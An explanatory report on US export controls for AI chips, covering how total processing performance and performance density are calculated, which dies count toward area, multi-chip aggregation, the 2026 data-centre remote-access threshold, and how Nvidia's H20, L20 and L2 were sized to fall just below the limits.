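According to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026), Huawei said in September that customers had deployed more than 1,000 of these 910C-based systems. In July, it exhibited a successor with 1,024 chips, which 陶 reports can be extended to 8,192. Shilov's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (2026) describes clusters of 15,488 chips connected by optical networking. A machine of several thousand chips acting as one is therefore no longer far-fetched, which weakens the argument that a ten-way split would be too difficult to network.

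Huawei's Ascend 950 shows that smaller dies can have advantages of their own. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Huawei reduced its dies from about 665 mm² in the 910C to about 400 mm² in the 950. Huawei probably did this because Chinese factories produce more defects, which make large dies especially costly. With two dies, the 950 has a TPP of about 8000 and a density of about 10. If an American company sold the same chip with only one die, its TPP of about 4000 would be under the limit of 4800, but its density, still about 10, would put it in the licence tier.

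Peak performance becomes harder to use as systems grow. Epoch AI notes that training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, and that the arithmetic circuits spend more time waiting for data at this scale. Huawei also can't make enough chips to compensate fully for each chip's lower performance. Epoch AI expects it to produce about 1.5 million in 2026, against Nvidia's 5.9 million. Adjusted for TPP, Huawei's output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million, which puts Huawei at less than 4 percent of Nvidia's total. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which the many-chip approach uses heavily. A CloudMatrix contains 3,072 stacks of it, compared with 576 in Nvidia's rack.

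Companies like TSMC could make small American-designed chips, so a buyer would not depend on Chinese factories in the same way. But matching Huawei's expected output for 2026 with chips just under the 1600 floor would take about 8.8 million of them, each with its own package, memory and network connection.

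## Which silicon counts as die area

A chip's die area is often harder to find than its TPP. When CSET classified more than 100 chips under the October 2023 rule, it could not calculate performance density for some of them because it could not find their die area. A published area may also be the wrong one to use. Someone who sent BIS questions about the rule pointed out that the physical die area in a product specification can differ from the area in the legal definition.

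For a chip with a single logic die, such as the A100, the chip's die area is the same as the area BIS counts. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe performance density as TPP divided by the chip's die area, which gives the right answer for most of Nvidia's older products. It can give a wrong answer for packages that combine several kinds of die, because BIS counts only some of them.

### The wording of the definition

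A technical note to entry 3A090, which the Bureau of Industry and Security reprinted in February 2025, defines the applicable die area. It is measured in square millimetres and "includes all die area of logic dies" made on a process node with "a non-planar transistor architecture".

"All die area" means the whole die, including the parts that do no matrix arithmetic, such as the cache (a small, fast memory on the die) and the connections to other chips. Counting only the arithmetic circuits would give much higher densities. It would also be hard to check, since officials and designers would have to agree on where each circuit ends.

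BIS does not define "logic dies" in the note. In the chip industry, logic usually means circuits that process or route data, as opposed to memory, which stores it.

The transistor condition applies to the manufacturing process, so a logic die made on a non-planar process counts in full, however few transistors it has. The condition depends on the shape of the transistors, not the name of the node. Elsewhere in the same entry, BIS tells chip factories to be suspicious of logic chips that are from the "16/14 nanometer node" or below, or that have non-planar transistors, but the area definition includes only the non-planar condition. The usual cutoff of about 16 nm therefore has exceptions, such as logic dies from Intel's 22 nm process, where the company introduced FinFETs, which are non-planar.

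### Kendler's briefing and the written guidance

BIS held a public briefing on the new rules on 6 November 2023, before they took effect. According to CSET, Thea Kendler, the assistant secretary of commerce for export administration, clarified there that the entire area of a non-planar logic die counts, including caches, but that separate memory stacks, such as HBM packaged with the logic chip, do not.

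Counting cache as die area can change a chip's classification. Suppose a data-centre chip has a TPP of 4000 and an 800 mm² die, a quarter of which is cache. Its performance density is 5.0, which puts it in the notification tier. Excluding the cache would reduce the area to 600 mm² and raise the density to 6.7, moving the chip into the licence tier.

On 29 December, the agency published written answers in BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for “Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items”* (2023). They confirm both of Kendler's points and add three more:

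- In a package of chiplets, the exporter counts the logic chiplets with non-planar transistors and leaves out those with planar transistors.
- If logic dies are stacked on top of each other, the exporter adds up the area of every level. The questioner had asked whether the largest level alone would do.
- BIS knew of no single logic die with both planar and non-planar transistors, and offered to consider concrete examples.

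Morgan Lewis' *Navigating the New Export Maze* (2024), a law firm's guide for clients, repeats the FAQ answers. BIS can revise those answers without amending the rule, so they give an exporter less certainty than the definition does. But the definition quoted in the FAQs matches the one BIS reprinted in 2025 word for word, so there is no obvious reason to think the answers have lapsed.

Since a correction by BIS (2024), a notification for a chip in the less strict tier must state the chip's performance density. But the exporter is often a distributor that didn't design the chip and doesn't know its area. In the FAQs, BIS tells exporters without the figure to authorise the agency to ask the designer, and says it probably already has the information.

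### The parts of a modern package

The table applies the definition and the guidance to the silicon in a modern AI chip.

| Part | Does its area count? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Non-planar compute die, including its cache | Yes | Definition, Kendler, FAQs |
| Non-planar input/output die | Yes | Definition and FAQs, though neither names such dies |
| Planar logic die | No | Definition, FAQs |
| Non-planar logic dies in a stack | Yes, every level | FAQs |
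| Separate die containing only cache | Unclear | None |
| Passive interposer | No | Definition |
| Memory dies in an HBM stack | No | Definition, Kendler, FAQs |
| HBM base die from a non-planar process | Probably not | FAQs, but the definition could support counting it |

An input/output (I/O) die handles traffic between the compute dies, the memory and the rest of the system. It does little or no matrix arithmetic, but it processes and routes data. BIS says in its FAQs that HBM is excluded because it "is memory, not logic". By that distinction, an I/O die is logic.

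A passive interposer is a slab of silicon with wiring that connects the dies mounted on it. It has no transistors, so it can't be a logic die with non-planar transistors, and its area doesn't count. An active interposer also contains working circuits. If those are logic circuits made with a non-planar process, the interposer is another level of a logic stack and its area counts.

Cache-only dies are harder to classify. Since 2022, the chip designer AMD has sold processors with an extra cache die bonded to the processor die. The cache die stores data, so BIS's reason for excluding HBM seems to apply. But it is made with the same kind of process as a logic die, and the same memory would count if the designer had put it on the processor die. Kendler's exclusion of "separate memory stacks" might cover cache dies, but her example was HBM.

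### HBM base dies

Every HBM stack has a base die at the bottom, which passes data between the memory dies above it and the processor. Memory makers used to build base dies on their own memory processes, with planar transistors, so those dies could not have counted as die area. For HBM4, which reached the market in 2026, TSMC makes SK Hynix's base dies on a FinFET process, and Samsung makes its base dies on its own 4 nm process. These newer base dies contain logic and have non-planar transistors, so they count on a literal reading of the definition.

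The FAQs, however, suggest that the base die should be excluded. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that "all this area should be excluded" for HBM, and the base die is part of the stack. The later control on HBM sold separately also supports exclusion. Under that control, BIS treats memory permanently attached to a "logic integrated circuit designed as a control interface" as HBM, so the combination is classified as memory even though the interface die is logic. But this wording was written for a different paragraph of the entry and doesn't mention applicable die area.

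Counting the base dies of HBM stacks can greatly lower a chip's performance density. A chip with a TPP of 4000 and a 400 mm² logic die has a density of 10, which puts it in the licence tier. If it has four HBM stacks, each with a base die of roughly 100 mm², counting those dies would double the area and halve the density to 5, moving the chip to the notification tier. With eight stacks, the density would be about 3.3. If base dies counted, a designer could lower a chip's density by adding memory, which would also make the chip faster at many AI tasks.

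Excluding silicon whose status is in doubt seems the better reading. It is also safer for an exporter, because a smaller area gives a higher density, and a higher density never puts a chip in a less strict tier. Excluding cache-only dies is safer for the same reason.

Whether an HBM base die counts as die area will be harder to decide if designers move more of the processor's work into it. BIS could ask whether the die mainly serves the memory or mainly computes, though it hasn't said it would. It already uses a similar test in its control on separately sold HBM, which doesn't cover a package of memory and logic whose "dominant function" is processing.

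### Adding up the dies in AMD's MI300X

For a package with several dies, the formula becomes:

performance density = (sum of the TPPs of all processing units) ÷ (sum of the areas of all non-planar logic dies)

A die that adds area but no TPP lowers the chip's performance density. The effect can be large, as in AMD's MI300X, a data-centre chip from 2023. Its eight compute dies, made by TSMC on a 5 nm process, sit in pairs on four I/O dies made on a 6 nm process. Both processes use FinFET transistors. The I/O dies contain a large cache and the connections to eight HBM stacks, and the whole assembly rests on a passive interposer.

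AMD advertises 1307.4 trillion dense operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 20,918. Commonly cited estimates put each compute die at about 115 mm² and each I/O die at about 370 mm², so the compute dies total about 920 mm² and the I/O dies about 1480 mm².

| Silicon counted | Area | Density |
|---|---|---|
| Compute dies only | 920 mm² | 22.7 |
| Largest level only (the I/O dies) | 1480 mm² | 14.1 |
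| Compute and I/O dies | 2400 mm² | 8.7 |

The last row follows BIS's guidance, so the MI300X has a density of about 8.7. Counting only the dies that do the arithmetic would give a figure 2.6 times as high. The areas are approximate, but even if the true total were 10 percent larger, the density would still be well above the licence-tier threshold of 5.92.

The choice of area doesn't affect the classification of the MI300X, whose TPP is more than four times the limit of 4800. Patel and colleagues listed the MI300 among the chips that the 2023 rule blocked. The choice would matter for a smaller product. Suppose AMD put one of the compute dies on one of the I/O dies and sold the pair for data centres. The TPP would be about 2615 and the area 485 mm², so the density would be about 5.4. The chip would be in the notification tier, though its density is close enough to the licence threshold of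 5.92 that more exact areas could change the tier. If only the compute die counted, the density would be 22.7 and the chip would be in the licence tier.

### Moving circuits to a planar process

I/O circuits gain less from newer processes than arithmetic circuits do, because much of their size depends on the electrical signals they send and receive. Designers therefore often put them on a separate die made with an older, cheaper process. The density rule discourages doing so if the older process is planar.

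In the example of one compute die on one I/O die, if AMD redesigned the I/O die for a planar 28 nm process, that die would no longer count. The applicable area would fall from 485 to 115 mm², and the density would rise from 5.4 to 22.7. The chip would move from the notification tier to the licence tier, even though its arithmetic circuits were unchanged and the product as a whole used older technology. A 12 nm FinFET I/O die would not have this effect, because its area would still count.

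A chip made entirely on a planar process has no applicable die area, so its density would be its TPP divided by zero, which is undefined. The natural reading is that it can't meet a density condition, so only the TPP limit of 4800 can bring it under the controls. Treating the density as infinite would instead put every planar data-centre chip with a TPP of 1600 or more in the licence tier, which makes little sense for a measure meant to leave older technology alone. BIS has not addressed the point in the definition or the FAQs.

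Planar chips can be more capable than their age suggests. Google's first Tensor Processing Unit, a 28 nm chip in use from 2015, performed 92 trillion 8-bit integer operations per second, for a TPP of 736, on a die smaller than 331 mm². At the same performance per square millimetre, a die at the printing limit of 858 mm² would have a TPP of about 1900, and a package with two of them about 3800. That package would fall outside both tiers with 1716 mm² of silicon, while a non-planar data-centre chip with the same TPP would need more than 2375 mm² to do so.

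This is a rough upper estimate for a chip that could train models, because Google's chip handled only integers and was meant for running trained models. Training usually needs floating-point numbers, whose circuits take up more space. But better design can make up for some of the disadvantage of an old process. *Breaking the Memory Wall for AI Chip with a New Dimension* (2020) describes Sunrise, an AI chip made on a 40 nm process. Its designers report that it outperformed two competing chips, made at 12 and 16 nm, per unit area. The designers chose the competitors and made the comparison themselves, so it doesn't show that planar chips generally match newer ones. It does show that an old process can produce a chip with high performance for its area, and the density test would not apply to such a chip.

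A package that mixes planar and non-planar dies can have an oddly high performance density, because BIS adds up the TPP of all the processing units, whatever their transistor type, but divides by the area of the non-planar logic dies alone. For example, a package whose only dies are planar compute dies with a total TPP of 2000 is not controlled. If the designer adds a 50 mm² non-planar die to manage the connections, the applicable area goes from zero to 50 mm² and the density becomes 40. Read literally, the rule and BIS's guidance would then put the package in the licence tier because of a die that does none of the arithmetic, though BIS might not insist on this result.

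### Blank silicon

If all the area of a logic die counts, a designer could in principle lower the density by leaving part of the die empty. The empty area needed is the TPP divided by the density limit, minus the area the circuits occupy.

A chip one-ninth the size of an H100, with a TPP of 1759 on 90 mm², would need more than 550 mm² of die area to fall outside both tiers, so its designer would have to add about 460 mm² of blank silicon. The die would still fit within the printing limit, but each chip would take up about six times as much of the wafer. A chip a quarter the size of an H100, with a TPP of 3958, would need more than 2470 mm², or at least three dies.

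In October 2023, a week after BIS released the rule, Patel and colleagues wrote that Nvidia could not use blank silicon to get around the density limits "because the regulation accounts for that". They did not explain how. Whether they were right depends on where the blank silicon is:

- A separate blank die in the package has no circuits, so it isn't a logic die and doesn't count. Here Patel and colleagues are right.
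- Blank space on a working logic die is part of "all die area". The definition has no exception for unused space, and in the FAQs BIS told exporters to count "the area of the whole nonseparable logic die". Here their claim has no support in the text.
- A separate non-planar die with only a token circuit would be a logic die on a literal reading. BIS describes a chiplet as having "a well-defined subset of functionality", so it could object that a die with no real function isn't one.

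BIS's answers on die area don't mention blank silicon. The main comments from industry objected to the limit itself. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2024), which represents nearly all of the US chip industry by revenue, argued that there was no logical reason to treat data-centre chips with a TPP below 4800 more strictly if their density was 5.92 or more. It asked BIS to let exporters use the notification procedure for such chips. That change would have removed any reason to add silicon just to get below 5.92, but the February 2025 text still excludes these chips from the procedure.

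BIS might still treat a padded die as an attempt at evasion. In its 2024 corrections, the agency warned exporters not to "structure transactions to avoid a license requirement", although it was discussing supply chains for chip-making equipment, not chip design. But the history of the A800 suggests that a padded die would be legal, since CSET says Nvidia "legally developed" chips below the 2022 thresholds.

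Cache counts as die area but adds nothing to TPP, so adding it lowers performance density. It can also make the chip faster in practice by reducing the time it spends waiting for data. A company can also permanently disable some of the arithmetic circuits on an existing large die. The disabled circuits still count as area, so the density falls along with the TPP, and the company avoids the cost of designing a new die. Nvidia's H20 for China combines a large die with a low TPP in this way.

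A large die can also make it harder for a factory to show that a chip falls outside the licence tier. Under the due-diligence rules of January 2025, a factory may have to presume that an advanced logic chip belongs in that tier unless it can show, among other options, that the packaged chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The factory can estimate the count by multiplying the die area by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre. At 100 million per square millimetre, the estimate reaches 30 billion for a 300 mm² die, even if most of the die is blank. The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledges that this estimate may be far too high and lets the factory count the transistors in the design file instead.

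## Where one chip ends: package, circuit board, server and data centre

The thresholds for TPP and performance density apply per chip, so their effect depends on what counts as one chip. A tenth-size H100 has a TPP of 1583, which is below the floor of 1600. If its maker solders two to a circuit board and the board counts as one chip, the board has a TPP of about 3166 and is in the licence tier.

Counting several identical chips as one raises the total processing performance (TPP) but, like splitting a chip, leaves the performance density unchanged. A broader definition of a chip therefore makes the rule stricter, because it brings groups of small, dense chips above the TPP floor.

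### What the regulations call an integrated circuit

BIS wrote entry 3A090 for "integrated circuits", not chips. As Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) describes the licence tier, an integrated circuit can have one or more digital processing units. The export regulations recognise several types, including these:

- A monolithic integrated circuit is a circuit formed in or on a single piece of semiconductor, according to the definition quoted by The IT Law Wiki. A bare die is one.
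- A multichip integrated circuit is two or more monolithic ones bonded to a common substrate, meaning a sheet of base material that can hold components.
- A three-dimensional integrated circuit is a set of dies or circuit layers joined by vertical connections.

A package of chiplets fits the second description, since its dies share a substrate inside the housing. CSET treats a printed circuit board as a substrate too, so several packages bonded to one board form a single integrated circuit. On this reading, an exporter calculates TPP and density at the highest level of integration, up to and including the board. CSET says the controls have worked this way since October 2022, and that a manufacturer therefore can't avoid them by putting several weak chips on one board.

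### Packages on one circuit board

BIS's guidance supports adding up the dies in a package. In its December 2023 answers, BIS told exporters to count each non-planar logic chiplet "within the package". BIS's *Definitions of terms as used in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* similarly adds up transistors across the advanced logic dies "within the final package".

BIS doesn't tell exporters in either document to add up separate packages on a board, and some of its other wording suggests that they shouldn't:

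- The regulations have a separate term, "electronic assembly", for a group of connected components that people can normally take apart. The components can include integrated circuits, so a board with several packages fits this description well.
- In BIS's *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2023), the agency lists integrated circuits and electronic assemblies as different kinds of product.
- According to a copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile from August 2026, licence applicants had to state the total TPP of each item they exported, which they found by adding the TPP of each integrated circuit. This implies that one item can contain several integrated circuits with separate scores. (The same passage refers to country quotas, which came from the now repealed AI Diffusion Rule, so the instruction may no longer apply.)

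CSET's reading is possible because a circuit board is literally a sheet of base material that holds components. But if every board with several chips were an integrated circuit, the term "electronic assembly" would apply to much less. Adding up dies within a package is well established, but adding up packages on a board rests mainly on CSET's interpretation. A company with a borderline board would be wise to ask BIS for a formal classification.

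Even on CSET's reading, it is unclear which board counts. In Nvidia's eight-GPU H100 servers, each GPU is soldered to its own small board, and the eight small boards plug into a larger one. CSET refers to packages "bonded" to a common board, which probably excludes removable modules.

### One design from die to rack

Suppose a company designs a data-centre die with a TPP of 700 and an area of 70 mm², made with non-planar transistors. It puts two dies in a package, four packages on a board, eight boards in a server and eight servers in a rack. The performance density is 10 at every level.

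| Level | Total TPP | Total area | Does the classification add up TPP and area? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare die | 700 | 70 mm² | Only one die |
| Package | 1400 | 140 mm² | Yes |
| Circuit board | 5600 | 560 mm² | Yes according to CSET, but BIS's guidance doesn't confirm it |
| Server | 44,800 | 4480 mm² | No |
| Rack | 358,400 | 35,840 mm² | No |

The package's TPP is below the floor of 1600, so 3A090 doesn't cover it. A third die would raise the TPP to 2100 and put the package in the licence tier.

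The two readings differ on the board. If BIS adds up the packages, the board's TPP of 5600 puts it in the licence tier, and two packages would be enough to reach that tier. If BIS treats each package separately, the board, server and rack need no licence under 3A090, although the rack has as much TPP as about 23 H100s.

A cautious designer could satisfy both readings by putting only one package on each board. This would cost more, because matching the TPP of a thousand A100s would take about 3,570 boards instead of about 890. But a server with eight such boards would contain no controlled chips and still have a total TPP of 11,200, more than twice that of an A100.

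### Before and after packaging

A die can also be in a different tier from the finished chip. In the example, a die with a TPP of 700 isn't controlled on its own, but a package with three of them is. CSET points out that each die in such a package always has a lower TPP than the package as a whole.

A finished chip with only one die can instead have a lower TPP than the bare die. The A100's die has 128 blocks of arithmetic circuits, but Nvidia enables only 108 in the product so that it can sell dies with a few defects. With all 128 blocks enabled at the same clock speed, the TPP would be about 5916 and the performance density about 7.2, compared with 4992 and 6.04 for the finished chip.

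The A100 is in the licence tier either way, but a chip nearer the thresholds could change tier. For example, a die of 820 mm² with a potential TPP of 5000 is in the licence tier. If the maker permanently reduces the TPP to 4700, the density falls from 6.1 to 5.7 and the packaged chip is in the notification tier. The change in tier matters when one company makes the dies and another packages them in a different country, because the product then crosses a border both as a die and as a packaged chip. Classification is also harder for the factory, because it may not know how many dies will share a package.

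### Entry 4A090 and the servers it leaves out

Data centres usually buy servers rather than loose chips. If BIS controlled only the chips, an exporter could install them in a computer and ship that instead. So in October 2022, BIS also created entry 4A090. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) describes it as covering computers, electronic assemblies and components that contain chips controlled under 3A090.

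Many servers and accelerator cards can encrypt data, which puts them under separate entries for encryption products. In 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added paragraphs marked ".z" to nine other entries so that these products remain subject to the AI chip controls. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirms that the stricter paragraphs of 4A090 and the related .z items cover products containing licence-tier chips.

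In its December 2023 answers, BIS describes the products to check as those containing integrated circuits "any of which meets or exceeds" the limits. An exporter must therefore check each chip separately, and a single controlled chip brings the whole server under the controls.

This also prevents a designer from lowering a dense chip's measured performance density by putting an older chip on the same board. Suppose a board holds a V100, with a density of 2.45, and a newer data-centre chip with the same TPP of 2000 on 331 mm². Together they have a TPP of 4000 on 1146 mm², or a density of about 3.5. If the board counted as one integrated circuit, that density would put it in the notification tier. But the newer chip is in the licence tier by itself, so 4A090 covers the board that contains it.

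Under the same wording, 4A090 doesn't cover a server of uncontrolled chips on separate boards, however many chips it has, because no single chip meets the limits. It covers a server with one A100 and a TPP of 4992, but not the example server with eight single-package boards and a total TPP of 11,200.

Some other BIS controls do add up performance across chips, but they use different measures. One is Adjusted Peak Performance, an older measure for whole computers that counts only operations on numbers of 64 bits or more. AI chips do most of their work on much shorter numbers, so they can score low on it. The 2022 rule also restricted exports for supercomputers in China. BIS defines a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 100,000 trillion operations per second on 64-bit numbers, or 200,000 trillion on 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet. About 12,700 V100s would reach the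 32-bit threshold.

### The data-centre threshold of November 2026

A Chinese company that couldn't buy H100s could still rent them abroad. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains that BIS had concluded in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that providing cloud computing capacity was not subject to the export regulations. CSET expected BIS to revisit this gap soon after the 2023 rule. When it announced the rule of 19 November 2026, BIS (2026) said it wanted to treat remote access more like physical shipments.

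The new rule requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer controlled chips and servers if the company knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defines "significant" as more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. The customers are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau. BIS reviews applications case by case and exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops.

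An H100 has a TPP of about 15,832, so a data centre that provided these customers with 758 of them, or about 95 eight-chip servers, would just exceed the threshold of 12,000,000. The newer B300 has a TPP of about 60,000, so about 200 of them, or fewer than three racks of 72, reach the threshold.

The threshold applies only to the computing power provided to the listed companies. The operator of a data centre with 10,000 H100s could rent 700 of them to Chinese customers and stay below it. According to Morrison Foerster, the total also includes access across "linked" data centres, which share resources and workloads over a network as a unified whole. An operator therefore can't avoid the rule by dividing one cluster between two connected buildings. Access at sites without such links appears to count separately. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider sending BIS comments on the threshold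 and how the agency adds up the total.

The rule also applies when a data centre changes its customers after receiving the chips. Morrison Foerster adds that covered US chips remain subject to the rule inside a foreign-made product, whatever their share of the product.

TPP measures speed, so the threshold doesn't limit how much computation a customer can do over time. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, which together have a TPP of about 32 million. The data centre would now need a licence to rent out that cluster. But 757 H100s could provide the same number of chip-hours in about five months, if the software ran equally well on the smaller cluster.

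BIS adds up TPP across many chips here, but the licence requirement covers only products that are already controlled. Morrison Foerster lists these as 3A090 chips other than separately sold high-bandwidth memory, computers under 4A090 and the related .z items. The density thresholds therefore still help decide which chips need a licence. A data centre could provide 6,001 V100s, with a total TPP of 12,002,000, to a Chinese company without triggering the new requirement, because a V100's density is too low for either tier. It would need a licence to provide the same number of newer data-centre chips that each have a TPP of 2000 and a die area of 331 mm².

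## Chips designed to fit under the density limits

The density test that BIS published in October 2023 immediately caught one of Nvidia's smallest data-centre products. Within a month, Nvidia had samples of three new chips that passed the test.

### The L4

The L4 is a low-power card for running trained models and processing video. It draws 72 watts, about a tenth of what an H100 can draw. Nvidia's data sheet lists its speed as about 242.5 trillion dense operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which works out to a TPP of 1940. Its die measures about 294 mm², so its density is 6.6, higher than the A100's 6.04. This puts the L4 in the licence tier even though its TPP is only 40 percent of the 4800 limit.

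*Where the Chips Fall*, a review of the controls by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes the density test as aimed at small but efficient chips, and the L4 is such a chip. About 2,570 L4s have the same TPP as a thousand A100s.

L4s would make a poor substitute for A100s in large training runs. An L4 reads its memory at 300 GB/s, compared with 2039 GB/s for an A100, and has no NVLink, so the chips would spend much of their time waiting for data. This helps explain why SemiAnalysis was surprised that the L4 exceeded the density limit.

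According to Patel and colleagues, many people in the Taiwanese supply chain expected Nvidia to ship a card called the L40S to China once the A800 and H800 were banned. The L40S has a TPP of about 5860, which is over the 4800 limit, so the rule blocked it too, regardless of its performance density.

### SemiAnalysis's forecast and its reversal

On 24 October 2023, a week after BIS released the rule, Patel and colleagues wrote that Nvidia had "no way to really game these rules" with another special chip for China, even an entirely new design. They argued that the density limit would push the company back to the level of its V100 from 2017, and that no permitted hardware would efficiently run large transformers, the type of neural network behind language models.

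The forecast proved wrong after 16 days. On 9 November, before the rule had taken effect, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) reported in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* that Nvidia already had samples of the H20, L20 and L2 and would start mass production within a month. They admitted they were surprised and described the company as "perfectly straddling the line" on both peak performance and density.

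The October forecast was nearly right about arithmetic performance. The H20, the strongest of the three, has a TPP only 18 percent higher than the V100's, on a die of almost exactly the same size. But it was wrong to infer from this that the chip would be bad at running language models, because the H20 reads its memory at 4000 GB/s, compared with 900 GB/s for the V100, and neither TPP nor performance density measures memory bandwidth.

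### How the H20, L20 and L2 fit

The performance and memory figures in the table come from a retailer's listings, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *New Nvidia AI GPUs designed to get around U.S. export bans*. The die areas are those of the stronger Nvidia products built on the same dies: the H100 for the H20, the L40 for the L20 and the L4 for the L2.

| | H20 | L20 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations per second | 296 trillion | 239 trillion | 193 trillion |
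| TPP | 2368 | 1912 | 1544 |
| Die area | 814 mm² | 609 mm² | 294 mm² |
| Performance density | 2.9 | 3.1 | 5.3 |
| Limit that held Nvidia back | TPP of 2400 | Density of 3.2 | TPP of 1600 |
| Distance below that limit | 1.3 percent | 1.9 percent | 3.5 percent |
| Memory | 96 GB | 48 GB | 24 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4000 GB/s | 864 GB/s | 300 GB/s |

Each of the three chips falls just below a different threshold. All are outside both tiers, so under 3A090 Nvidia could ship them to China without a licence or even a notification.

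Nvidia kept the H20's TPP to 2368 because the permitted density halves from 3.2 to 1.6 at a TPP of 2400. The H100's die is large enough for a TPP of about 2600 at a density of 3.2, but at 1.6 Nvidia would have needed a second large die to reach 2400.

The L20 is just under the density limit of 3.2. On its 609 mm² die, that limit corresponds to a TPP of about 1949, and Nvidia set the chip's TPP at 1912. The full-strength L40 has a TPP of about 2900 and a density of 4.8, which puts it in the notification tier.

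The L2 is exempt from the density test because its TPP is 1544, and BIS tests density only at 1600 or more. Above that threshold, its density of 5.3 would put it in the notification tier. Its memory is the same size and speed as the L4's, so it is essentially an L4 with a fifth less processing performance. A Chinese buyer can make up the difference by ordering five L2s instead of four L4s.

The published speeds also give some idea of how Nvidia weakened the chips. A GPU has ordinary arithmetic circuits as well as Tensor Cores, and disabling whole blocks or lowering the clock speed slows both equally. Nvidia seems to have slowed the two smaller chips this way, since the L20 has 66 percent of the L40's speed on both kinds of circuit and the L2 has 80 percent of the L4's. But the H20's ordinary circuits do 32-bit arithmetic at about two-thirds of the H100's speed (44 trillion operations per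 second against 67 trillion), while its Tensor Cores run at only 15 percent. Nvidia must have slowed the Tensor Cores separately. It had no reason to slow the ordinary circuits as much, because they score only 1408, compared with 2368 for the Tensor Cores.

Nvidia kept the full 900 GB/s of bandwidth between H20s, whereas the H800, designed for the 2022 rule, had only 400 GB/s. BIS had since dropped the bandwidth limit and tightened the limit on arithmetic performance, so Nvidia reduced the H20's arithmetic performance instead.

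The H20 has 22 percent more TPP than the L4, four times the memory and 13 times the memory bandwidth. Yet the density limits put the L4 in the licence tier and left the H20 uncontrolled, because the H20's die is nearly three times as large.

### Why the H20 could outrun the H100

SemiAnalysis estimated that one of the new chips, identified in its article's headline as the H20, would run large language models more than 20 percent faster than the H100. The H20 could be faster despite having less than a sixth of the H100's TPP because of how these models produce text.

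A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It works on a request in two phases, and *Prefill vs. Decode Bottlenecks* (Atmer, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes what limits each one. In prefill, the chip processes all the tokens of the user's prompt together, so it uses each piece of the model many times after fetching it from memory, and the speed of arithmetic is the limit. In decoding, the chip writes the answer one token at a time and has to fetch the whole model from memory again for each token, so memory bandwidth is the limit.

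As a rough example, suppose a model has 70 billion parameters, the numbers it learned in training, and each takes up 8 bits, so the model is 70 GB. To write one token, the chip must read all 70 GB and do one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 140 billion operations.

- The H100 reads memory at 3350 GB/s, so the reading takes about 20.9 milliseconds and the arithmetic 0.07.
- The H20 reads at 4000 GB/s, so the reading takes 17.5 milliseconds and the arithmetic 0.47.

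Each chip can do the arithmetic while reading from memory, so the arithmetic adds almost no time. The H20 is about 19 percent faster because its memory is faster by that amount, which accounts for most of the SemiAnalysis estimate.

The advantage depends on how many users the chip serves at once. With several users, the chip can read the model once and compute the next token for all of them. The reading time stays the same, but the arithmetic grows with each user. The table gives the time per token for the same model, assuming both chips reach their theoretical peaks.

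| Users served together | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.9 ms | 17.5 ms |
| 32 | 20.9 ms | 17.5 ms |
| 64 | 20.9 ms | 30.3 ms |
| 128 | 20.9 ms | 60.5 ms |
| 256 | 20.9 ms | 121.1 ms |

The H20 is faster than the H100 for up to about 44 users. Beyond that it quickly falls behind because its arithmetic circuits are too slow. In practice the crossover probably comes later, because the chip also stores data on each conversation and has to read it for every token, which uses bandwidth but needs little arithmetic. The H20 also has more room for this data, with 26 GB free after loading this model, compared with 10 GB on an H100.

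The H20 is much slower than the H100 at prefill. A prompt of 2,000 tokens needs 280 trillion operations, which take an H100 about 0.14 seconds and an H20 about 0.95. Training resembles prefill because the chip works on many tokens at once. Matching the peak arithmetic of a thousand H100s in a training cluster would take about 6,700 H20s. Calling the H20 "faster than the H100" is therefore fair for writing answers under a light load but badly wrong for training.

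Other evidence also suggests that a chip can lose much of its arithmetic capacity and still generate text well. In *A Hardware Evaluation Framework for Large Language Model Inference*, Zhang, Ning and colleagues (2023) built a simulator for testing chip designs on language models. They found that halving a design's arithmetic circuits and on-chip buffers left it with 95.3 percent of its performance. Del Sozzo and colleagues report that the speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips on 16-bit numbers has doubled about every 1.4 years, but their memory bandwidth only about every 3.3 years. Over five years, that means roughly 11 times the arithmetic with less than three times the bandwidth. A flagship chip therefore has spare arithmetic capacity when it decodes for a few users, and Nvidia removed that spare capacity.

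Tom's Hardware reported that a server with eight H20s cost about $200,000, compared with $280,000 for one with eight H800s. The H20 server cost nearly five times as much per unit of TPP, but about 40 percent less per unit of memory bandwidth if the H800's memory is as fast as the H100's. The lower price for bandwidth made it a good deal for a Chinese company that mainly wanted to serve a finished model. At $12,000 to $15,000 each, H20s were also cheaper than Huawei's competing Ascend 910B, which sold for about $17,000.

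Chinese companies bought them in large numbers. *The H20 Problem*, by the Institute for Progress (IFP), says that H800s and H20s made up the vast majority of the Nvidia chips behind DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Such models spend most of their time decoding, so the H20 became more useful after its release than Nvidia or BIS could have known in 2023.

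### The H20 licence requirement and its reversal

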